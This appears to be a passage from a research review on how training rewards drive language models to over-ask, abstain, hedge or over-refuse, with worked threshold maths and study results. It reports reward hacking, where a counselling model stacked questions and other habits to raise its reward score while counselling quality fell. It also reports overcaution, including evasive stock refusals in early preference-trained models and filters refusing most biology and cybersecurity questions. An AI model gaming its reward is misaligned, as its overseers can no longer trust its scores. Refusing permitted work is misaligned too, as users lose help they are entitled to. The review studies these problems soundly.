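| Always ask once | 100% | 0% | 0.684 |

Of the three, the one with the highest reward also over-asks the most, with a needless question in 69% of all episodes. A developer choosing by reward alone would pick it. This fits the break-even formula, under which failing to ask a needed question loses far more than asking a needless one.

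#### Training made the models stop too soon

Trained models did not behave like this. The researchers first trained the Qwen model to imitate the program that asks the right number of questions. The resulting model asked a question in every ambiguous episode and in no others, and earned an average of 0.938.

When an episode needs no question, the list contains a single object, so the model can tell whether to ask just by checking if there is more than one. The game is therefore a poor test of whether a model asks when it shouldn't. Deciding when to stop asking is harder, and only the episodes that need two or more questions test it.

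The researchers then trained the imitation model further with reinforcement learning, using three separate methods: GRPO, an older method called ArCHer, and their own method, BACE. ArCHer trains a second network to estimate the reward each possible message will lead to. The table shows how often each model answered after exactly the right number of questions. The figures for the three reward-trained models are averages over five training runs.

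| Model | One needed | Two needed | Three or more needed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.8% | 89.1% | 66.7% | 0.938 |
| GRPO | 99.2% | 70.2% | 35.0% | 0.926 |
| ArCHer | 98.5% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 0.918 |
| BACE | 97.8% | 85.3% | 83.3% | 0.940 |

Training with GRPO or ArCHer made the model worse at the longer episodes, and most of the errors came from answering too early. In a typical case, the user's request fits eight objects. Both trained models ask for the brand, which leaves five, and then for the side of the scene, which leaves two. They then guess between those two and pick the wrong one.

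The reward favours asking over that guess. With two objects left, the model has a 50% chance of guessing right, and a question that separates them raises this to 100%. Under the shop game's penalties, a question needs to raise the chance by only 5 percentage points to be worth asking. Training still moved the models away from asking.

The way GRPO learns may explain this. As in the accounts example, asking scores better on average, but a lucky guess scores 0.1 higher than asking. If every guess in a group of rollouts happens to be right, training makes guessing more likely.

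Over many groups, the unlucky guesses should outweigh the lucky ones. But fewer than 10% of the training episodes needed more than one question, and each GRPO run made only 38 to 66 updates to the model, so a short streak of lucky guesses could have had a lasting effect. This explanation is untested, but it fits the uneven results. In one of the five runs, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes, and by the end it answered after one question in 84% of the episodes that needed more.

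On the development set, the GRPO runs' average rate of failing to ask was 20%, with exactly the spread that would result if one run never asked and the other four always did. That is hard to reconcile with the test set, where all five runs asked on every ambiguous episode, because both results are supposed to come from the same point in training. Either way, the GRPO runs erred toward asking too few questions. Plain outcome reward also left the model rarely asking in experiments with CIGAsk, a method for rewarding useful questions.

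#### BACE

BACE separates the decision to ask from the writing of the question. At each turn, the imitation model, which is no longer trained, writes one possible question and one possible answer. A second component, the chooser, estimates how much reward each would lead to and picks the one with the higher estimate. Only the chooser learns from the reward, so a badly timed question doesn't change how the imitation model writes questions.

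A program also keeps a list of the objects that fit all the user's replies so far and gives the chooser the number left. Before the main training, the researchers take 150 episodes, copy the game at each point, and play out both asking and answering twice. This shows the chooser what each option is worth in the same situation. GRPO provides this comparison only if its rollouts happen to include both.

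After training, more than 99% of the chooser's decisions followed a single rule: ask as long as more than one object is left. The rule is close to ideal for this reward. The five runs behaved identically on all but two of the 2,483 test episodes.

The gain over imitation in average reward was only 0.002, and BACE needed more than five times as much computing time as GRPO. Shorter BACE runs could also go wrong, and in one the chooser ended up answering 53% of ambiguous requests without asking. Still, the BACE result shows that a model could learn to ask the right number of questions from this reward, so the early answers under GRPO and ArCHer came from how those methods learned from it.

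In a further test, the researchers gave a trained chooser the input it would get if the user's replies had ruled nothing out. In 218 of the 272 situations where only one object was actually left, it switched from answering to asking again, even though the reward it had trained on was unchanged. A model can therefore ask a needless question only because it has lost track of what the user has said, and someone reading the conversation could easily mistake this for caution.

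### Stacked questions in counselling

In some tasks, a reply can't be right or wrong the way a figure from a table can. Baldo and colleagues trained a model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. Each training example ended with the model's next reply to a patient, and the reward model scored only that reply.

As training went on, the reward kept rising while the quality of the counselling fell. On MindEval, a test of mental health conversations scored from 1 to 6, the model reached 3.69 and then dropped to 3.37. A separate language model read samples of the model's replies, looked for bad habits that seemed to raise the reward, and wrote a penalty for each.

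It found twenty habits, several of which involved how the counsellor asked questions. The counsellor asked two or more questions at once, offered the patient a menu of topics, or wrapped a simple question in long hypotheticals. In one example, a patient mentions meeting his wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream. The counsellor, apparently misreading the story, asks what she was like on that first date, then asks whether he would rather discuss his family or something else.

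By the end of training, more than 90% of the model's replies showed at least one of the twenty habits, and the average was over four per reply. With the penalties applied during training, the average was below two, and the MindEval score ended at 3.80. The counts include habits unrelated to questions, such as opening with "Okay", so they don't show how much the stacked questions alone increased or how much harm those questions did.

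Stacked questions appeared again when the researchers trained on longer conversations with a simulated patient, in which the reward model could see the counsellor's earlier replies. They also appeared after the researchers retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that favoured replies without the known habits. But the model that searched for bad habits had been told that "stacking multiple questions" was a typical one. This primed it to find stacked questions, so their return in every run is weaker evidence than it seems.

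Of the cases of over-asking here, this one has the strongest evidence that the reward was the cause. The researchers trained the same starting model with two different rewards, and the habits were much rarer under one of them. The model asked more because the reward model gave high scores to replies with questions, perhaps because they looked attentive. The questions were not hedges against being wrong, since the reward had no penalty for a wrong answer.

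The result also limits what we can conclude from the history of single-reply labels. When raters want a finished answer, training on such labels leads a model to guess. But psychologists judging a counsellor may well prefer a reply that gets the patient to talk more, and a reward model trained on their choices can then lead the model to ask more questions.

### Safe questions in a medical consultation

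A medical assistant has more reason to hedge, since a wrong statement can be dangerous. In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to question simulated patients and then give a diagnosis. A judge model scores every message the trained model sends. An unsafe message gets −1.0, and one with faulty reasoning or wrong medical facts gets −0.75. Any other message gets a weighted average of eight ratings, including how well it gathers information and whether it avoids unwarranted certainty. The diagnosis gets a separate score of 1 if right, 0.5 if partly right and 0 if wrong.

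In theory, this reward favors safe questions. A question about when the pain started contains almost no medical claims that could be wrong, while a diagnosis can lose points for inaccuracy. The scoring rules don't deduct points for the number of questions. If each question earned 0.3, nine would total 2.7, more than a correct diagnosis earns.

The published results don't show the model asking too many questions. On a test with simulated patients, the relevance score for its questions rose from 74.1 before training to 87.5 after. Scoring each turn seems to have improved the questions, since a version trained without those scores reached only 82.1. That version's diagnoses were also right less often, 52% of the time instead of 60%.

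The relevance of the model's questions doesn't show whether it asked too many, because a relevant question can still make no difference to the diagnosis. The model was right 36% of the time after one turn, 58% after five and 60% after ten, so the last five turns added two percentage points. With the shop game's penalties, each question would have to add five points to be worth asking. A patient with a serious illness might accept five more questions for those two points, so whether the model asked too many could depend on how much is at stake.

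### Models in public use

Researchers can measure how often a commercial model asks clarifying questions, but they usually don't know what reward it was trained on. *LHAW* compared several leading models of early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced. It took long tasks that software agents could complete, deleted one or two pieces of information, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user. In 70 of the 285 altered tasks, agents could reliably work out the missing information themselves, so asking about it would have been unnecessary.

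OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, while Google's Gemini models asked too few. Other commercial models have also tended not to ask. On the 17 vague IN3 tasks, the older GPT-4.1 asked questions on three and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two.

GPT-5.2 asked a lot of questions but wasn't the most successful model. One group of *LHAW* tasks required agents to use many different software tools. For this group, the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could each solve at least once in three attempts when given full instructions. The table shows the results when two pieces of information were missing.

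| Model | Solved without asking | Solved with the option to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.5% | 72.6% |

All three did much better when they could ask questions, but still failed on about a fifth of the tasks or more. An agent can ask unnecessary questions and still miss the one that matters, so asking many questions doesn't mean it has asked enough.

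GPT-5.2's questions could come from a reward that punishes errors, but they could equally come from a bonus for asking, example conversations, the instructions that accompanied the tool, or losing track of a long task. OpenAI's Model Spec warns against trivial questions, but it describes the behaviour the company wants and doesn't disclose the scores used in training. Only someone with access to the training process could run the retraining test that would determine the cause.

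## How does abstaining compare with asking?

Asking works better than abstaining when the user can supply what the model lacks; otherwise, abstaining works better. Both avoid the penalty for a wrong answer, so training with such a penalty can encourage either. Which one a model learns depends partly on the score for "I don't know" and on whether the model can distinguish an unclear request from one that is too hard for it.

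### Chow's rule

The usual way to train abstention is with a three-way reward. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses *w*, and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering has an average reward of (1 + *w*)*p* − *w*, as before, so abstaining pays better when

*p* < *w* / (1 + *w*)

Chow's rule sets the threshold for abstaining, as it did for deferral when questions carried no penalty. With a penalty of *w* for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *w*/(1 + *w*), which is 50% at *w* = 1 and 90% at *w* = 9. A developer who wants answers only when that chance is above some level *t* should set the penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*).

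If abstaining earns *a* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (*a* + *w*)/(1 + *w*). In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) treat *a* as the value of whatever happens next, such as passing the request to a human expert or a stronger model. If the user in the accounts example could easily find the figure without help, abstaining might be worth 0.5. At *w* = 1, the model should then abstain when its confidence is below 75%.

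Rewarding abstention is equivalent to penalizing errors. With an error penalty of *w* = 1, a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error scores −1. Adding 1 to each score and halving the result gives 1, 0.5 and 0. This rescaling leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, trains a model exactly as a penalty of 1 does.

The rule also applies while a model is still working on a problem. Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to read a model's internal state and estimate the chance that its final answer would be right. The model abstains as soon as the estimate falls below *a*. On olympiad mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the other abstention methods they tested. Its internal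 state evidently held a lot of information about which attempts would fail.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making things up because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks give 0 both to a wrong answer and to "I don't know". This is the three-way reward with *w* = 0, which makes Chow's threshold zero, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

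Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it scores 64 on average, and if it abstains when it doesn't know, it scores 60. The guessing model would rank higher on a leaderboard, even though it gave 36 wrong answers on average. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, guessing would score 28 on average and abstaining would still score 60.

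Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from text and can't always distinguish false statements from facts. They say the errors persist because of how models are graded, and they propose changing the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. They think adding more tests for made-up answers would achieve little, presumably because the old benchmarks would still reward guessing. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes the three-way reward as the new scoring rule.

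The three-way reward would make abstaining worthwhile on such benchmarks, but asking would still earn nothing unless the grader also let the conversation continue.

### The three-way reward in training

*TruthRL* (2025) brought the three-way reward into GRPO training, with *w* = 1, and later methods build on it. Its advantage over right-or-wrong scoring shows up in a single group of rollouts. Here the model makes four attempts at a hard question:

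| Rollout | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

In this group of four rollouts, right-or-wrong scoring discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, while the three-way reward makes it more likely. If the other three rollouts had all been correct, the abstention would have had an advantage of −1.73 under either reward. At *w* = 1, training makes abstention more likely only when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group. Accordingly, abstention rose on some groups of questions and fell on others in *TruthRL*'s training runs.

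### What each response leaves to the user

Asking and abstaining both leave the request unanswered for now, but they have different consequences:

| | Asking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the remaining work | The user adds a detail and the model finishes the job | The user, or someone else, has to find the answer |
| Whether the reward scores an answer | Yes, if the model answers after the reply | No |
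| What the user learns | That a particular detail is missing | That the model can't give a reliable answer |
| How a model can exploit the reward | Ask and never answer, or get the answer from the simulated user | Abstain on requests it could have answered |

A clarifying question also implies that something in the request is unclear. If the model actually can't do the calculation, asking "Which year do you mean?" misleads the user about the problem, and they may rephrase the request several times before giving up. If the model says "I don't know" instead, the user can at least look elsewhere right away.

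Adding abstention to the reward also removes one reason to ask needless questions. If unfinished episodes score 0 and questions carry a penalty, abstaining scores higher than asking a question to put off answering.

Raising the penalty for errors can move a model from answering to asking and then from asking to abstaining. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right now and a 70% chance after the user's reply, and a question costs 0.1. The expected rewards are:

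| | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.4 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| Ask, then answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking beats answering at all three penalties, but it beats abstaining only when *q* is above (*w* + *c*)/(1 + *w*). This threshold is 55% at *w* = 1 and 82% at *w* = 4, so a developer who raises the penalty to get more questions may get more abstentions.

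The model can also ask first and then decide whether to abstain. The 70% might be an average over two equally likely replies from the user, one that leaves the model 95% sure and one that leaves it 45% sure. At *w* = 4, it could answer after the first and abstain after the second. Asking would then be worth 0.275, more than abstaining straight away. But the model has to be able to tell the two situations apart, and its training has to include conversations in which it can both ask and abstain. *TruthRL* and the other abstention methods below train on single responses or on searches, with no user to ask.

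### Unclear requests and missing knowledge

A model can be equally unsure about two requests that call for different responses. Suppose it has a 40% chance of being right on each. In the first, the user hasn't said which of several years they mean, and a reply would raise the chance to 95%. In the second, taken from the earlier calculation illustrating deferral, no reply would help. With *w* = 1 and a penalty of 0.1 for asking, asking is worth 0.8 on the first request and −0.3 on the second. Abstaining is worth 0 on both. The model should therefore ask about the first and abstain on the second, but it can't make that choice from its confidence alone.

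*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can make this distinction. Its benchmark, ConfuseBench, has 650 cases: 250 in which the request is ambiguous, 250 in which the model lacks a document it needs, and 150 in which the model has everything it needs but still gets the answer wrong. The researchers sorted the cases by experiment. For example, if a model failed even with all the right documents, they attributed the failure to limited ability.

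The model then had to choose between asking the user, searching for more documents, and reasoning step by step. These options match the three kinds of case. The table shows how often models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose the right remedy for each kind:

| Model | Ambiguous request | Missing document | Limited ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 19% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 12% | 14% |
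| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 12% | 2% |

The models attributed the problem to the request most of the time, whatever the real problem was, so the high figures in the first column don't show that they were good at spotting ambiguity. The request was ambiguous in only 39% to 41% of the cases where they did this. About 38% of the benchmark is ambiguous, so a model that always attributed the problem to the request would have been right almost as often.

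In one example, the user asks for the best yoga class in New York, and the model has a document about classes in London. The model responds, "Are you referring to London?" The request was clear, and the model needed a better document. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model gave more weight to the document than to the user's words.

This looks like hedging, but the experiment can't establish that. It didn't vary the models' training rewards, and the models had to pick one of three remedies, so they couldn't answer directly or say "I don't know". They may have chosen to ask the user simply because it seemed the most natural of the three. The result does show that a question from a model is weak evidence that the request was unclear.

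Liu and colleagues found a partial fix in examining the question before sending it. If a reply to the question would also answer the original request, the model has only rephrased the request, and the problem is the model's own lack of ability. Otherwise, the researchers make up a reply and ask the model for a different one. For "Which city are you referring to?", a model given "New York" can easily offer "London", so the user has to decide. For a factual question, the model tends to repeat the reply it was given, which suggests that it should search. With this check, GPT-4o identified the source of the problem in 61% of cases, up from 49%. A developer could use the first part of the check to find questions that only ask the user to do the task.

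### When the request itself lacks information

Some requests are clear in meaning but lack the information needed to answer them. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) give the example of a problem that defines *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A bare "I don't know" is accurate but unhelpful. They trained a small Qwen model to abstain and then state what is missing, which gives the user much of the benefit of a clarifying question.

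The reward depends on whether the request has an answer. If it doesn't, the model earns 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judges that the first identified the missing information. If the request has an answer, a correct reply earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" loses 1. About 30% of the training requests had no answer.

The last penalty is meant to prevent needless abstention. Suppose the model gets half of the answerable requests right and always explains its abstentions correctly. With no penalty, abstaining earns more reward on average when the chance that the request has no answer is above one in three. A penalty of 0.5 raises this threshold to one in two, and a penalty of 1 raises it to three in five.

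Liang and colleagues trained the model with each of these penalties:

| Penalty for abstaining on an answerable request | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: also identifies what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
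| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

With no penalty for abstaining, the model abstained on more than a third of the requests it should have answered. That was 15.8 points more than with a penalty of 1, and the model answered 11.1 points fewer of these requests correctly. About 70% of the extra abstentions therefore replaced correct answers.

A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the problem, and doubling it changed little. With the higher penalty, abstention on unanswerable requests was four points higher, although the thresholds predict that it would be lower. A difference that small between two training runs may be chance.

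Teaching abstention also reduced accuracy. A version of the model trained without unanswerable requests got 67.5% of the answerable ones right and said "I don't know" to only 0.5%. The final model, which was trained with unanswerable requests, was about ten points less accurate. Liang and colleagues emphasize that it still scored higher than the untrained model, but a developer choosing between the two training methods would give up those ten points to teach abstention.

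The reward suits requests with missing information, but it has another drawback for answerable requests that are too hard for the model. It gives −1 for an honest "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so the model does better to guess, which is the reverse of Chow's rule.

### Setting the reward by difficulty

Two other methods adjust the reward for abstaining to the model's chance of success on each question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates this chance from the GRPO group. It divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts, leaving out abstentions, to get *p̂*. Its ideal reward for abstaining is 1 − 2*p̂*, which is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed.

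In a group of eight rollouts with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, one attempt in six succeeds, so abstaining should earn 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. Changing the abstention score from 0 to 0.67 raises the group's average, which lowers the correct answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54, even though training should encourage correct answers to hard questions. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate the advantages with the ordinary three-way reward and add the 0.67 afterwards. The abstentions' advantage then rises from 0.71 to 1.37, and the correct answer's stays at 2.12.

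Their formula has the same 50% threshold for every question as the reward they present it as improving on. Answering is worth 2*p̂* − 1 on average, which is less than 1 − 2*p̂* exactly when *p̂* is below one half. The adjustment increases the incentive to choose the better option but doesn't change which option is better.

The measured gains are small. Pan and colleagues used an F1 score, which is high only if a model abstains on most unanswerable questions and rarely abstains on others. They report that *TIAR* had the best F1 in five of six categories of *AbstentionBench*, but this count combines two categories where it came first or tied for first with Llama and three where it did so with Qwen. *TIAR* had a higher F1 than the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good more than a third of the time. Each result comes from a single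 training run. When the researchers added only 0.3 of the adjustment, the model did worse than with none, which suggests that random variation between runs affects the results about as much as the method does.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report stronger results in *To Answer or to Abstain*. Their method, AWA-RL, trains a model that searches Wikipedia to answer multi-step questions. Before this training, they run a version of the model that never abstains and estimate *p*, the proportion of the time it gets each question right. During training, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns 1 − *p*^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. They lower the reward for abstaining when the model abstains more often than the estimates predict, and raise it when the model abstains less often.

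If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, its expected reward for answering is 0.4. Abstaining earns 0.6 when γ is 1, so it is the better choice, but it earns only 0.17 when γ is 0.2, so answering is better. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 reduces the break-even success rate from 50% to about 25%. The researchers wanted this bias towards answering because searching takes effort that saying "I don't know" doesn't.

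The table shows averages over three benchmarks, for models that first imitated examples of good searches:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

With AWA-RL, the share of questions the model got wrong fell from about 44% to 28%, while the share it got right fell by 2.3 percentage points. The model avoided nearly seven errors for each correct answer it lost. A user would benefit as long as a wrong answer does at least 15% as much harm as a right one does good.

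AWA-RL also did better than the fixed reward of 0.2 on both accuracy and reliability, even though the two have similar break-even points. Setting the reward by difficulty seems to have helped the model learn which questions to skip. It may also have made training more stable, since models that had not first imitated the examples almost always abstained when trained with small fixed rewards.

Neither formula would work unchanged for clarifying questions. A low success rate shows that a question is hard for the model, but not whether the user could make it easier. To set a reward for asking in the same way, a developer would also have to estimate *q* by continuing the conversation past the user's reply.

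### Vague wording

A model can also hedge by giving an answer too vague to be easily marked wrong. "The amount was probably somewhere around 70,000" is a weaker claim than "73,260". Unlike a question, a vague answer doesn't prompt the user to supply the missing detail, and unlike "I don't know", it may leave them thinking they have an answer.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) deals with this problem in image captions. A judge model compares each caption with a reference caption and the image, and the more numerous and severe the errors, the lower the reward. Vague phrases such as "possibly" or "red or orange" could avoid some of these deductions, so the judge counts a vague claim as an error if the image clearly shows the answer.

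A separate program counts vague phrases and allows one for every 90 words. Each phrase beyond that multiplies the reward by about 0.905. A 200-word caption with five vague phrases is three over its limit of two, so it keeps 74% of its reward.

When the researchers left this penalty out, the model used 1.75 vague phrases per 100 words. With the penalty, it used 0.89, just under the 1.1 allowed without a deduction. The numbers of false claims and missing facts barely changed, so a direct penalty can reduce vague wording without making answers much less accurate or complete. The comparison doesn't show that the deductions for errors caused the vagueness, because both models were trained with them.

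The researchers also trained models on a single overall score for each caption. These models made fewer false claims, but their captions were shorter and left out more of what was in the image. Omissions are harder for readers to notice than abstentions, because a short caption gives no sign that anything is missing.

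## How does over-refusal compare with asking?

Over-refusal can arise the same way as over-asking. If a safety reward penalizes harmful answers heavily and unhelpful ones lightly, a model that can't tell whether a request is harmful scores best by refusing. Asking a question first could spare harmless users a refusal. But asking what a request is for works less well than asking what it means, because a user who intends harm can lie about their purpose.

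### The break-even point for refusing

Suppose that helping with a harmless request earns 1, helping with a harmful one loses *d*, and refusing scores 0. If the chance that the request is harmful is *h*, helping has an average reward of (1 − *h*) − *dh*, so refusing pays better when

*h* > 1 / (1 + *d*)

This is Chow's rule again, with the chance that the request is harmless in place of the chance of being right.

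Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked phone, and 90% of the people who ask this have forgotten their own passcode, while 10% are holding someone else's phone. With *d* = 19, helping has an average reward of 0.9 − 1.9 = −1.0, so the model scores higher by refusing, even though nine out of ten people it turns away meant no harm. If *d* is 4 instead, helping averages 0.5, and the model scores higher by helping.

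A developer can also deduct *u* for refusing a harmless request, which raises the threshold to (1 + *u*)/(1 + *u* + *d*):

| Penalty for helping with a harmful request (*d*) | Refuse above, if *u* = 0 | Refuse above, if *u* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% |
| 19 | 5% | 9.5% |

At *d* = 19, even a deduction of 1 isn't quite enough to make the model help with the phone.

A reward can penalize needless refusals only if the training includes harmless requests. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) score final answers to harmful requests by how safe they are, so a flat refusal gets the maximum score. They also include ordinary requests, scored for helpfulness, to keep the model from refusing everything.

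Over-refusal and over-asking guard against errors that hurt different people. A wrong figure from a table mostly hurts the person who asked for it, so it makes sense to let users set the penalties for errors and questions. The victim of a stolen phone isn't part of the conversation, and the user can't reasonably choose *d* on the victim's behalf. If the harm is 19 times as large as the benefit of helping, refusing the phone request is the right policy, even though it over-refuses nine times out of ten.

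### Evasive replies in early preference training

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic describe running into this problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Raters tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. A reward model then learned to give the other reply a higher score. "I can't answer that" is hardly ever the more harmful reply, and the researchers think refusing was probably enough for a very good score.

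Many of their early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. As a partial fix, they trained on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. They also planned to have raters choose the best reply in future, since choosing the worst one shows a model what to avoid but not how to handle a harmful request well.

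Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgments of harm with a model's. A model criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies using a short list of written principles, and the researchers trained it to imitate the rewrites. A language model then used the principles to choose one reply from each pair, and those choices trained the reward model. Human raters still judged helpfulness. The final model was "virtually never evasive" and explained its objections to harmful requests.

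The researchers also told human raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, but used those ratings only to compare models. The instructions therefore can't be why the model stopped being evasive, though they may have widened its lead in the comparisons. The method changed both the example replies and the reward, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward.

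Too much training with the new reward made some replies overly harsh and added stock reassurance to others, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Like the earlier stock refusal, this reassurance was presumably safe to say whatever the user had asked.

### Over-refusal in 2025 and 2026

Tests of over-refusal mostly use harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest mixes such requests with unsafe lookalikes, for a total of 450 prompts. Current models do well on the older tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the classic over-refusal tests as close to saturated, after testing six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections.

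Models that take spoken input refuse harmless requests much more often. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless spoken requests that sounded harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. The average rate fell for every model when the researchers added a written description of the background. *AOR-Bench* attributes the refusals largely to models making too little use of background information, and asking the user a question wouldn't necessarily fix that.

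Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But when Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more harmless ones, as a model with a lower threshold for refusing would.

Some of the remaining over-refusal now comes from safeguards outside the trained model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned them conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but testers who concentrated on the affected subjects saw far more refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI recorded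 refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in the Agents' Last Exam test. By September, Anthropic had reduced the false alarms in Fable 5.1, though its safeguards still triggered more readily than Opus 5's.

In these cases, the refusals come from a separate filter, for which the developer chose a cautious threshold. The model didn't learn them from a reward, so retraining it with a different reward wouldn't remove them.

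Benchmarks also have to choose a threshold. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The second part stops a model that refuses everything from coming first, but the index gives refusals more weight. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as data privacy, where context matters a lot and a question about the user's situation might help most.

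#### How the tests score a question

A test with only two outcomes has no category for a clarifying question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a scorer that looks for refusal phrases and counts any other reply to a harmless request as a success. A model could get a perfect score on the harmless requests by replying "What is this for?" to all of them. The same reply would fail on the toxic requests, where only a refusal counts. But a model that refused the obviously toxic requests and asked a question in response to the rest would do well on both sets without answering any request.

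Other tests make the opposite mistake. Standard evaluations often count clarifying questions as refusals, as Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. It is better to label the behaviours separately. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a judge model records whether a reply refuses, whether it asks something and whether it answers, so a reply can count as both a question and an answer.

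### Grading the output

OpenAI's safe-completion training removes much of the need to guess what the user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with guessing through two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen". OpenAI's o3, trained to either comply or refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second. The wording changed o3's guess about the user, but the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

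The new method scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. A reply can score well for helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation. If a full answer to the firework request scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, its reward is 0.2. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety, but if it scores 0.1 for helpfulness, its reward is 0.1. General guidance without the dangerous details might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6.

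So a bare refusal is no longer the safe choice. GPT-5, trained this way, declined to give the figures requested for the firework, but it pointed to the relevant standards for people running a licensed display and offered to draw up a checklist for suppliers.

The researchers compared two test models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave fewer unsafe answers when the user's intent was unclear, and was about as safe on plainly benign and plainly malicious requests. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's safety policy, judged both pairs on 2,000 prompts:

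| Model | Judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model with safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The automated scores are weaker evidence than the human reviewers' preference. The four-point helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition, so a model that adds advice to its refusals is bound to score higher, whereas nobody told the human reviewers to mark refusals down. The biggest gain on the automated scale, over one point, was on malicious requests. On benign requests, where over-refusal would show up, the gain was small.

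Safe completions also made the remaining mistakes less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

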